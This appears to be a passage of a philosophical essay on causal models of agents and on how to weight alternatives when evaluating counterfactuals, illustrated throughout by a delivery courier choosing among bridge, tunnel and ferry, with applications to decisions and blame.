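If agents are defined as systems that adapt to changes in the effects of their actions, the definition raises the question of how much they must know about causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that adapts well to enough changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

The courier illustrates how the proof works. Suppose we know what it earns and pays, but not the probability c that the tunnel lane is closed. We arrange for traffic to be heavy with probability m and light otherwise, and tell the courier the value of m. The bridge is then worth 10(1 − m) dollars and the tunnel 10(1 − mc) − 1 dollars, so the tunnel is better when m(1 − c) is above 0.1. We raise m and see when the courier changes its route. If it switches to the tunnel at m = 0.2, we can infer from its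 choices alone that 1 − c is 0.5, so the lane is closed half the time.

Richens and Everitt generalise this to all the variables that affect the agent's utility. They consider every *local* intervention, which changes a variable's value without making it depend on other variables, and every random mixture of such interventions. For almost all environments where the best decision depends on the state of the environment, the optimal policies under these interventions determine the entire causal graph and its probabilities. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, we can recover an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the agent's *regret* (how far its expected utility falls below the best possible), as long as the regret is small. Conversely, a good enough causal model lets us find good policies after any such intervention.

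The theorem applies to an agent that is told what has changed and whose decision doesn't affect the environment variables its utility depends on. The courier meets the second condition because its route affects neither the traffic nor the lane. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions where the agent's actions do affect its environment. The 2026 paper considers agents that see only their own history, so anything they know about their environment must be in their memory.

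Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their agent can see the full state of the world and has to achieve up to n sub-goals in sequence. Its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state. We can then work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

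√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for n = 51 and 0.03 for n = 501. An agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of sub-goals.

The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, because the agent will tend to pick the one it is more likely to achieve. For example, we could let the courier bet on whether more than k of its next 100 tunnel trips will be late. We can estimate roughly how often it is late from the value of k at which it changes its bet. No such method works for an agent that pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that this kind of agent's policy can be optimal even when we can infer nothing about the probabilities from it.

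*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and can't fully observe their environment. The extended theorem also applies to agents with a narrower range of abilities than the original required.

None of this determines what an agent would have to conclude about counterfactuals. The best policy after each change depends only on the probabilities of outcomes under interventions. Models A and B of the office assistant give the same probabilities for these outcomes and differ only in their counterfactuals. An agent that chose phrasings for users could therefore adapt perfectly to every change without having learned which model is true. Richens and colleagues say that a world model can simulate counterfactual trajectories only with "additional structural assumptions".

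The 2025 theorem guarantees even less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. If two variables change together and the first affects the second, an agent can plan perfectly using the probability of each joint change. Those probabilities are almost always compatible with causation in either direction, so the agent can pursue any goal without knowing which variable is the cause, unless someone might intervene on one of them.

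### Choosing the variables

The procedure in *Discovering Agents* takes its variables as given. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* objects that the procedure requires variables that fall naturally into decisions, utilities and chance events. For a system trained with reinforcement learning, we have only an enormous graph of every computation in its training history. We would first have to find the convenient variables in that graph, which may be most of the work of finding an agent. The post suggests requiring the high-level model to be an exact transformation of the computation, so that every way of carrying out a given high-level intervention has the same high-level effects.

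The objection needs some qualification. The models that Ward and colleagues and Richens and Everitt use start with variables already divided into decisions, utilities and chance events, but Kenton and colleagues use a procedure that produces these labels. They still assume a list of variables, a separation between variables and mechanisms, and a definite way to measure and set each one.

They also show that the labels depend on the list. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, the blueprint determines what thermometer gets built, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings:

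| Variables in the model | Labelled a decision | Labelled a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

Kenton and colleagues think each of these descriptions is reasonable for some purpose. But "if the agent had decided differently" means a different blueprint in the first model and a different thermometer in the second. A different blueprint may still lead to the same thermometer, so the two suppositions can have different consequences.

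### Two ways to change one goal

The procedure also requires us to change the agent's goal and see how it responds. For a system in training, this can be as simple as editing the line of code that calculates the reward, but a trained network may have no single component that holds its goal. According to *Math for AI safety*, a mathematical theory would still have to provide a precise definition of a goal that we could use to measure what an AI system is pursuing.

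Suppose a neural network controls the courier. It reads a written instruction and a map that shows the tolls, and its instruction is to be punctual. What would it do if its goal were to avoid tolls? We could make this change in two ways:

- *Retraining*: we reward the network for every trip without a toll. The only toll during training is in the tunnel, and the network learns never to enter the tunnel.
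- *A new instruction*: we replace "be punctual" with "avoid tolls". The network checks the map and takes whichever route is free.

Both versions of the courier take the bridge today, but if the city moves the toll from the tunnel to the bridge, the retrained courier still takes the bridge and the instructed courier switches to the tunnel. By the behavioural test, only the instructed courier was trying to avoid tolls. The counterfactual "If the courier had wanted to avoid tolls, it would have switched to the tunnel when the city moved the toll to the bridge" is therefore false if we implement the antecedent by retraining the courier, and true if we implement it by giving the courier a new instruction. The retraining case seems realistic, since the CoinRun agents learned to reach the end of the level when their designers wanted them to collect the coin.

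We could naturally reply that retraining gave the courier only the goal of avoiding the tunnel, not the goal of avoiding tolls. But we reached this description by seeing what the courier did when the toll moved. If we accept a method of changing the goal only when the courier then behaves as our theory of that goal predicts, we are judging interventions by their results, as Sofia did with Omar's attempts to set B to 5.

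Neural networks partly avoid this problem, because researchers can set the activation of any neuron exactly. Richens and Everitt describe a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Other researchers found activations that represented the position on the board. When they edited these activations, the network's predictions changed to fit the new position, even for positions unlike any in its training. We can therefore sometimes intervene on what a network represents as well as on its individual neurons.

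To do the same for a goal, we would need to find activations that have a consistent effect across many situations. Editing them would be a much better candidate for "changing the courier's goal" than retraining, because it would leave the rest of the network unchanged. But we might find several sets of activations that redirect the courier today and have different effects after the toll moves. We could measure the effect of each edit exactly and still not know which one counts as changing the goal.

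### Agency relative to a model

One response is to treat agency as a way of describing a system, and to judge the description by how well it predicts the system's behaviour, rather than look for a single correct answer. Frederik Hytting Jørgensen predicted in a forum comment that Pearl's framework would probably not be a good one for agency, but he has since helped to develop a definition of this kind within that framework.

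*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines an agent relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality. A mechanism is an agent if it responds to every setting of the other mechanisms as that standard requires, given that utility function. A rock qualifies if we give it a utility function that values every outcome equally. To exclude such cases, the paper calls an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

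They also remove utilities from the causal graph and treat each one as a function of the graph's variables. If one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, their utility nodes would be related by logic, not causation, and we couldn't change one without changing the other. Removing these nodes avoids treating an agent's goal as an event to intervene on, although they bring back a node for preferences in an example where those preferences change.

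The number of agents we find can depend on the model's level of detail. Kenton and colleagues discuss an *actor-critic* system, in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor chooses the action with the best prediction. The detailed model has two agents, and neither aims directly at the reward, because the critic aims at accurate predictions and the actor at high ones. A coarser model has one agent, which maximises the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarser model correctly summarises the effects of interventions on the detailed one, so both descriptions are right at their own level.

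They also tested how well this approach predicts behaviour in a simulation of five countries, whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much to pollute. After changing the citizens' preferences, they predicted each country's pollution by treating the country as a single agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this reduced the error by 95% under one voting system and by 89% when the median vote decided. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it increased the error by 9%. Treating a country as an agent therefore improved predictions for some countries and worsened them for others, which is hard to explain if calling a country an agent is only a figure of speech.

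This is a good reply to the complaint that labels depend on the choice of variables, since we can compare models by how well they predict, but it does little to solve the problem of realisations. In the voting example, a pollution tax and a public campaign can both count as the same reduction in a citizen's preference for pollution. This is harmless if the two have the same effect on everything in the model, but a campaign might also change how citizens respond to their neighbours. Jørgensen and colleagues add few general restrictions on which detailed interventions count as a given high-level one, and think any further restrictions must come from the context.

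### Starting from the agent's own actions

Taco Cohen's *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (2022) begins with actions that transform the state of the world, such as a robot carrying out a policy, and introduces variables and mechanisms later. Causal models usually begin with variables and interventions that a human expert has chosen, which doesn't help a robot that has to learn about causes for itself.

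An abstract model is accurate if we get the same result whether we perform an action and then summarise the new state, or summarise the old state and then apply the abstract version of the action. A mechanism is a way of predicting one variable from others, and it must stay reliable across different actions. An action is an intervention on a variable if it disrupts that variable's mechanism and leaves the other mechanisms intact.

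This makes clear how the courier could have come to take the tunnel. The courier has a command that sends it there, and the realisation that matters for its decision is the one this command produces. We can then test whether the command is an intervention on the route by checking whether it leaves the traffic and the tunnel lane alone. If someone else sent the courier through the tunnel by closing the bridge, that would be a different action with its own effects.

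The courier has no command for having a different goal. Its engineers can change its goal by retraining the network or rewriting its instruction. If we start from their actions instead, these are two separate actions with different effects, and the question "What if the courier had wanted to avoid tolls?" doesn't specify which one the engineers would have taken.

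## What could fix the weights

The ferry example is a simple test for any proposed source of weights. The courier is late with probability 0.5 if it takes the tunnel and is never late if it takes the ferry. If w is the weight on the tunnel and 1 − w is the weight on the ferry, the probability that the courier would still have been late had it not taken the bridge is 0.5 × w.

Suppose the company blames the courier for a late parcel only if this probability is below 0.3, that is, only if w is below 0.6. Suppose also that the courier's log shows three tunnel trips for every ferry trip.

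| Weighting | w | Probability of still being late | Blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for tunnel and ferry | 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| Past record of three to one | 0.75 | 0.375 | no |
| Equal weights, with two ferry boats listed separately | 0.33 | 0.17 | yes |
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | undecided |

A looser standard would hide the problem. If the company asked only whether the parcel would more likely than not have been on time, it would blame the courier under every weighting with w below 1.

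Equal weights depend on how the options are listed, even if they seem fair when nothing favours either route. In the third row, listing the ferry's two boats separately lowers w to a third, although nothing about the river or the courier has changed. Weights based on the past record avoid this problem, and using them amounts to applying Pearl's tie-breaking provision to "not the bridge". But Pearl's taxi example showed that a record of choices among three options may not reveal what happens when one of them is gone.

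### General causal probability

Lassiter proposes to weight each realisation by how well it would explain the antecedent. We start with the facts of the case and drop those that helped to make the antecedent false, along with everything that depends on them. Call the remaining facts F\*. The weight of an intervention that makes X true is then

P(X | F\*) / Σ P(X′ | F\*),

where the sum runs over all the interventions that would make the antecedent true.

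In Lassiter's version of the firing squad, the colonel fails to give the order with probability 0.01, and each rifleman fails to fire with probability 0.1 even if ordered. Would the prisoner still have died if the two riflemen had not both fired? Exactly one of them fires with probability 0.99 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.178. Neither fires with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.020. The prisoner dies only in the first case, so the answer is 0.178 / 0.198, or about 0.9. If the colonel is soft-hearted and gives the order only half the time, it becomes much more likely that neither would have fired, and the answer falls to 0.09 / 0.595, or about 0.15. (Lassiter gives 0.28, which seems to be a slip in the arithmetic.)

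This rule has the advantage of taking the weights from probabilities already in the causal model. Counting severed arrows would give the same weights for a strict colonel and a soft one. Lassiter's rule also explains why "If it were raining or snowing in Washington, it would be raining" sounds right. If rain has a probability of 0.02 and snow 0.001, rain gets about 95% of the weight. For the courier, the rule gives a w of 0.75 if the model's probabilities for the route match the log.

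The rule helps much less when we don't know how the antecedent variable gets its value. In the hallway with two switches, Lassiter assumes that each switch is equally likely to be up or down. "If the switches were not both up, the light would be off" then has a probability of 2/3, which might explain why many people called the conditional indeterminate. But this is just equal weighting again, since the assumption gives each of the three realisations a probability of 0.25. If each switch were down only a tenth of the time, the conditional's probability would be 0.18 / 0.19, or about 0.95.

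The step that drops facts also causes trouble. The courier's lateness depends on its route, so we drop it, and Lassiter then resets any background factor that directly affects a dropped fact, which in the courier's model includes traffic. We would therefore forget that traffic was heavy, and the probability of being late by tunnel would fall from 0.5 to 0.15. With a w of 0.75, the final answer would be 0.11 instead of 0.375, and the company would blame the courier after all. If we had made traffic an explained variable with its own background factor, we would have kept the fact that it was heavy. Lassiter calls this part of the proposal a first pass.

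### Chance just before the choice

Another candidate is objective chance, such as the chance that a radioactive atom decays within an hour. *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (Hájek, 2025) describes theories that replace similarity between worlds with chance. One of them, Skyrms' Thesis, evaluates a counterfactual by the chances just before its antecedent became definitely true or false. Dorothy Edgington likewise holds that the correct value for "If A had been the case, C would have been" is the chance of C given A, just before A turned out false. For the courier, this is the chance of a late arrival given that it doesn't take the bridge.

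Hájek argues for this approach by treating most counterfactuals as hypothetical predictions. When we say that a cup would have fallen if someone had released it, we go back to a time when someone could still have released it and forecast what would follow. Nobody judges an ordinary forecast by how much the predicted future resembles the actual one, so it is odd to judge a hypothetical one that way. We also need chances for other purposes, and scientists have methods for estimating them. Suppose the courier's software picks at random among the remaining routes whenever it rejects the bridge, with odds of three to one for the tunnel. The tunnel's 0.75 chance in those cases is then a fact about the courier, and a speaker can get it wrong.

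But suppose the software is deterministic, and its inputs that morning guaranteed that it would choose the bridge. Every other route then had zero chance, so w would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Some philosophers reply that chances can exist even in a deterministic world. Statistical mechanics, for example, is a probabilistic theory built on deterministic laws of motion. Edgington points out that "if you had tossed the coin" doesn't describe the toss in enough detail for deterministic laws to predict the result. We can still give heads a chance of about one half, because nearly any reasonable spread of ways to toss a coin gives heads about half the time. It is harder to assign chances to the other routes "if the courier had not taken the bridge", because different ways of changing the software's inputs could give very different proportions of tunnel and ferry trips.

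We also have to choose which moment's chances to use. Hájek wants a time shortly before the antecedent, "but not too shortly". If we went back only one second, we would have to imagine Nixon suddenly lunging for the nuclear button. As a rough guide, Hájek suggests that we typically imagine a time when the antecedent had its best chance of coming true, but he allows the choice to be somewhat vague.

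Whether the courier gets the blame can depend on how that vagueness is resolved. Suppose that at 7:30 the courier was waiting beside the ferry dock, so if it had departed from its plan, it would probably have taken the ferry, and w was 0.2. By 7:50 it had driven past the dock, so the tunnel was the only alternative left and w was 1. The probability that it would still have been late is 0.1 at 7:30 and 0.5 at 7:50.

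Another problem arises if the traffic became heavy only after the courier chose a route, for reasons unrelated to the choice. Pearl's method keeps the heavy traffic, because the route didn't affect it. On a strict reading of the chance account, we go back to a time when traffic had only a 30% chance of becoming heavy, which gives 0.15 for the tunnel. That is a sensible forecast, but it leaves out our knowledge that traffic did become heavy that morning.

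### What people treat as normal

People answer questions like these easily, so perhaps we should use the weights they already have. *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* (Quillien, Szollosi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of John, who usually drives to work in 20 to 30 minutes but today took 40. If he had taken less than 40 minutes, how long would he have taken? An answer of 33 minutes sounds better than 2. It is a compromise between a typical value, such as 25, and the value closest to his actual time, 39.

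Setting the weights by closeness alone would give strange results. Hájek points out that if the closest worlds are those where a person's height changes least, then someone under 7 feet tall would have been exactly 7 feet tall if they had been at least that tall. Setting the weights by typical values alone would leave out what happened today.

Quillien and colleagues tested how people make the compromise. They recruited 294 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 207, after excluding 26 who misunderstood the causal story and 61 who hadn't learned the frequencies well enough. Participants studied an invented animal that eats between 1 and 10 berries a day. They saw data for 40 days, and on half of these the animal had a certain enzyme in its blood. There were three groups:

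- The first learned that the enzyme makes the animal eat either very few or very many berries, and that without it the animal eats a moderate number.
- The second saw the same figures, but learned that eating affects the enzyme.
- The third saw figures in which the enzyme and the eating were unrelated.

Participants then answered questions such as "On a day when the animal ate 1 berry, how many would it have eaten if it had eaten more than 1?" by rating how plausible each possible number was. If people just prefer numbers close to the real one, all three groups should favour 2 or 3. But someone in the first group could infer that the animal probably had the enzyme that day, assume it would still have had the enzyme in the imagined alternative, and so find 9 or 10 berries plausible as well.

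The first group's answers followed this pattern and differed significantly from those of the other two groups, which didn't differ detectably from each other. People therefore seem to work out what caused the actual event and then imagine small changes to those causes, as an earlier model by Lucas and Kemp predicts. For the courier, this would mean working out what kind of morning it was and imagining what the courier does on such mornings. If its three-to-one preference for the tunnel disappears in heavy traffic, w should be 0.5 for a morning with heavy traffic, not 0.75.

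These habits may have a purpose. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, consider a game in which Alice draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins if both balls are coloured. One box has 1 green ball and 9 black ones, and the other has 4 blue balls and 6 black ones. Alice draws green and blue. On their theory, people decide which draw caused her win by imagining other ways the round could have gone and judging how strongly each draw correlates with winning across these alternatives.

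If people imagined each draw with its real probability, the correlation would be 0.61 for the green ball and 0.25 for the blue one. If each draw kept its actual result half the time and was otherwise random, the correlations would be 0.72 and 0.52. The green ball matters more in both cases, but by much less in the second. Quillien and Lucas report that their theory fits people's judgements better than several competing theories do. They suggest that this way of imagining alternatives helps us find causes that would also work in other situations.

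Weights that are good for picking out causes can be bad for estimating probabilities. Quillien and Lucas stress that someone may imagine a green ball half the time while knowing that its probability is 0.1, and nobody should bet as if it were 0.5. Quillien and colleagues also doubt that the question about John has a "normatively correct" answer. So although their experiment shows that people share a method of weighting, which helps explain why they so often agree, it doesn't show that the company should use that method to assign blame.

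Ignoring abnormal alternatives would also be a mistake. Hájek makes this objection to a theory on which worlds with atypical events are always less similar to ours. Suppose a city has 1,000 deliveries a day, each with a 1% chance of something odd happening. By this theory, if the courier had taken the ferry, nothing odd would have happened to any given delivery. It follows that nothing odd would have happened all day, although the probability of such a day is less than 1 in 20,000. Giving abnormal alternatives a small weight avoids this result.

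### The decision maker's own judgement

The weights could also be personal, like the probabilities in ordinary decision theory. Suppose an on-time delivery is worth $10 to the courier's owner and a late one nothing. Traffic is heavy, so a bridge trip will certainly be late. The owner can pay for an instruction that rules out the bridge but leaves the rest to the courier. The instruction is worth 10 × (1 − 0.5w) dollars to her. If she would pay at most $6.25 for it, her w is 0.75, and if she would pay at most $7.50, her w is 0.5.

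Halpern and Piermont's *Subjective Causality* shows how much we can recover about someone's causal beliefs from preferences of this general kind. The decision maker ranks actions that set variables to particular values, including conditional actions such as "if traffic is heavy, set the route to the tunnel, and otherwise do nothing". Her preferences must satisfy five axioms:

1. *Cancellation*: if two lists of actions prescribe the same interventions equally often in every circumstance, she can't favour one list item by item.
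2. *Model uniqueness*: she may be uncertain about the background factors, but not about the equations.
3. *Definiteness*: in every circumstance, an intervention gives each variable some definite value.
4. *Centeredness*: setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
5. *Recursivity*: no variable affects itself through a loop.

Halpern and Piermont prove that a decision maker's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are some causal model, probabilities and utilities under which she always prefers the action with the higher expected utility. They infer her causal beliefs from her preferences. Suppose that, when traffic is heavy and the lane is closed, the owner is indifferent between "send the courier by tunnel" and "send the courier by tunnel and also make it late". This suggests that she thinks the courier would be late anyway.

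She might also be indifferent because she doesn't care whether it is late. So over the circumstances she considers possible, the causal model is unique exactly when her preferences always determine a single value for each variable.

This is a good reply to the objection that causal beliefs are too obscure to measure. It doesn't yet cover the courier's case, because "rule out the bridge" isn't one of the actions in their framework. In earlier work based on closest worlds, Adam Bjorndahl and Halpern allowed an action for making any consistent statement true, which would include ruling out the bridge.

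Even so, satisfying the theorem's axioms only shows that someone's beliefs are consistent with each other. An owner who sets w at 0.1 because she has mistaken this courier for another can satisfy every axiom. Two owners can assign the same courier different amounts of blame for the same trip, and both can be consistent. Personal weights are fine for making one's own decisions, but a courier (or a human employee) could reasonably object to a verdict that depends on who the manager is.

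### Choosing with a range

If none of these sources is convincing, we can report the whole range, as the structural analyst in Pearl's dialogue does when he defines the effect of an "or" as an interval. The range is sometimes enough to make a decision. If the instruction to avoid the bridge costs $3, its net value is between $2 and $7, so the owner should buy it whatever w is.

At a price of $7, the net value is 3 − 5w dollars, which is between −$2 and $3. She needs a rule for choosing under imprecise probabilities, and two common rules disagree. If she compares worst cases, she should not buy, because she could lose $2. If she minimises her largest possible regret, she should buy, because buying could turn out at most $2 worse than not buying, while not buying could turn out $3 worse than buying. So to avoid choosing a weight, she has to choose an attitude to uncertainty.

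The company faces the same kind of choice about blame. If it blames the courier only when every weighting supports that verdict, it won't do so here, because the range extends to 0.5. If the courier has to show that it would still have been late, the company will blame it. Courts settle such cases by deciding who bears the burden of proof, and that may be better than inventing a precise w.

The owner can also avoid the problem by being more specific. If she can order the courier to take the ferry for the same $7, she gains $3 for certain and w no longer matters.

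### Indeterminate or false

Other philosophers accept that many counterfactuals have no settled truth value. Stalnaker's original theory used a single closest world for each antecedent, but in 1981 he allowed the selection of that world to be arbitrary. A counterfactual is then true if it holds on every admissible selection, false if it fails on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. It is indeterminate whether the composers Bizet and Verdi would both have been French if they had been compatriots, but true that they would both have been French or both Italian, supposing those are the only two candidates.

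"The courier would have been late if it had not taken the bridge" is false if the tunnel lane was open this morning, because the courier would have arrived on time by either the tunnel or the ferry. If the lane was closed, the sentence is indeterminate. Lewis's theory would make it false even then if the tunnel and ferry worlds are equally close.

The conversation may narrow the selection. If everyone knows the ferry was full, they will consider only the tunnel. But context can help only if the speakers have some relevant information or shared interest. The wording also matters. Hájek finds that nearly everyone rejects "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy", even though people who often visit Italy would be far more likely to be in Rome. Mentioning Baghdad seems to make it impossible to ignore.

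Hájek's own conclusion is more radical. He thinks that most of the counterfactuals we assert are false. The blog post *Most Counterfactuals are False* (2007), which takes its title from a paper of Hájek's, sets out the main argument:

1. If C might not have happened had A happened, then it is false that C would have happened had A happened.
2. In nearly all interesting cases, chance or vagueness makes it true that C might not have happened.

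A released cup would almost certainly fall, but there is a tiny chance that a gust of air would lift it or someone would catch it. By this argument, that chance makes the sentence "If I had released the cup, it would have fallen" false. Hájek thinks we accept such sentences because they are approximately true, much as we accept that France is hexagonal.

Leitgeb (2012) also bases counterfactuals on chance, but requires only that the chance of the consequent be very high, with a threshold that depends on context. This makes the counterfactual about the cup true, but it means that counterfactuals that are true separately may not be true when combined. If the threshold is 0.95 and each of 100 independent couriers had a 0.99 chance of arriving, we could truly say of each courier that it would have arrived. We could not say that all of them would have arrived, because the chance of that is only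 about 0.37. Hájek's threshold of 1 avoids this problem.

Others reject the first step. In the discussion under *Kocurek on chance and would*, one commenter holds that "it could happen" and "it would not happen" can both be true, and seem to conflict only because they can't both have a chance of 1. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, avoids Hájek's conclusion by supposing that basic facts about what would have happened make counterfactuals true. On this view, there could be a fact about whether a coin that nobody tossed would have landed heads. Hájek replies that this requires an enormous number of facts that nothing explains.

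Such facts wouldn't give the company a usable weight either. If it is simply a fact that the courier would have taken the tunnel, the true w is 1, but the company can't observe this and still has to decide how confident to be.

Hájek's scepticism concerns the word "would", so it doesn't support the charge against Pearl. Hájek accepts counterfactuals about probability, such as "If the coin had been tossed, it's 50% probable that it would have landed heads". In the courier's case, such a statement needs a value for w, which Hájek would take from the chances.

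### Deciding without determinate counterfactuals

If most counterfactuals are false or indeterminate, that seems to be a problem for a theory that tells us to choose by what would happen. Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, defends such a theory, which evaluates an act by the outcomes that would be likely if the agent performed it. Hedden argues that this theory is different from causal decision theory, and better, because causation and counterfactual dependence do not always coincide.

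One kind of case is overdetermination, where an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a reliable courier is about to deliver a document, and the sender could pay for a second courier who would deliver a copy first. The second courier would cause the document to arrive, but the document would have arrived anyway. A theory that counts causing good outcomes in an act's favor might recommend paying, whereas on Hedden's theory the arrival is no reason to pay.

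Gallow replies that Hedden's theory is a version of causal decision theory, and by far the most popular one. The dispute is partly about what the founders of causal decision theory meant. Gallow's more important observation here is that the standard formulations of the theory are equivalent only if there is always a fact about what would happen.

The courier's owner can see what goes wrong without such facts. Suppose she values each outcome by the probability that it would follow from ruling out the bridge, and gives indeterminate sentences a probability of zero. The lane is open half the time, so "the courier would be on time" gets 0.5. When the lane is closed, the result is indeterminate, so "the courier would be late" gets 0. The two probabilities add up to only 0.5, and the rule's advice now depends on how she writes down her values:

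| How she scores the outcomes | Bridge | Ruling out the bridge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time $10, late $0 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| On time $0, late −$10 | −$10 | $0 | $10 |

If the instruction costs $7, she should refuse it on the first scale and buy it on the second, even though both scales describe the same preferences. Lewis's version of causal decision theory avoids this by averaging over the chances of the outcomes, which sum to 1. For this choice, those chances have to reflect how likely it is that the courier would use the tunnel. Decision theory can therefore work without determinate counterfactuals, as long as it still has some weights.

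The courier itself is in a better position than its owner. It doesn't have to evaluate "not the bridge", because it can consider the tunnel and the ferry separately and choose one. An agent can often remove this kind of ambiguity by describing its options as finely as it can control them. The owner's instruction is ambiguous because it leaves part of the choice to someone else, and then w is a prediction about what that other agent will do. (Neither method settles whether an agent facing a predictor should consider changing its act or its policy.)

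Looking back is harder, since nobody is left to choose the route. In *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, Hájek points out that judging an act by its consequences requires comparing it with acts that nobody performed. If we considered only actual consequences, the act performed would trivially have both the best and the worst consequences. In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Peet and Pitcovski (2022) raise a puzzle about indeterminacy for the view that an event harms someone to the extent that they would have been better off without it.

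Suppose the customer lost $10 because the courier took the bridge and was late. If it had not taken the bridge, she would have been better off on average by between $5 and $10, depending on the weighting. The choice therefore made her worse off in expectation under every weighting, but how much compensation she should get depends on which one is used.

### Correct for which purpose?

The claim that we have no principled way to assign weights could mean that no single weighting is correct for every purpose, or that no weighting is justified for any purpose. The courier example supports the first reading and counts against the second.

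An insurer that wants to know how often, over many heavy mornings, a parcel would still have been late if the courier had missed the bridge trip can use the courier's record on days when the bridge was closed. The owner considering ruling out the bridge can read the code that selects the next route, even if it conflicts with the log. In both cases the purpose determines which evidence is relevant, and that evidence can show that a proposed weight is wrong.

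Blame may require a different standard. To judge whether the courier chose badly, the company could compare the bridge with what a careful courier would have done given the same information. If a careful courier would have taken the ferry, the probability of still being late is zero and the company should blame this courier, even if the courier's own software would have sent it to the tunnel. The company could use a w of 0 here and a w of 0.75 to forecast next month's delays without contradicting itself. It would be wrong only if it used the forecast to excuse the courier on the grounds that the courier's second choice was also bad.

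Some questions have no such purpose. Someone might ask what would have happened had the courier not taken the bridge, and be unable to say whether they mean its likely second choice, its best alternative or the smallest change to the morning. More data about the courier won't show which weights they want, but we can still give them the range from 0 to 0.5, or a separate answer for each route.
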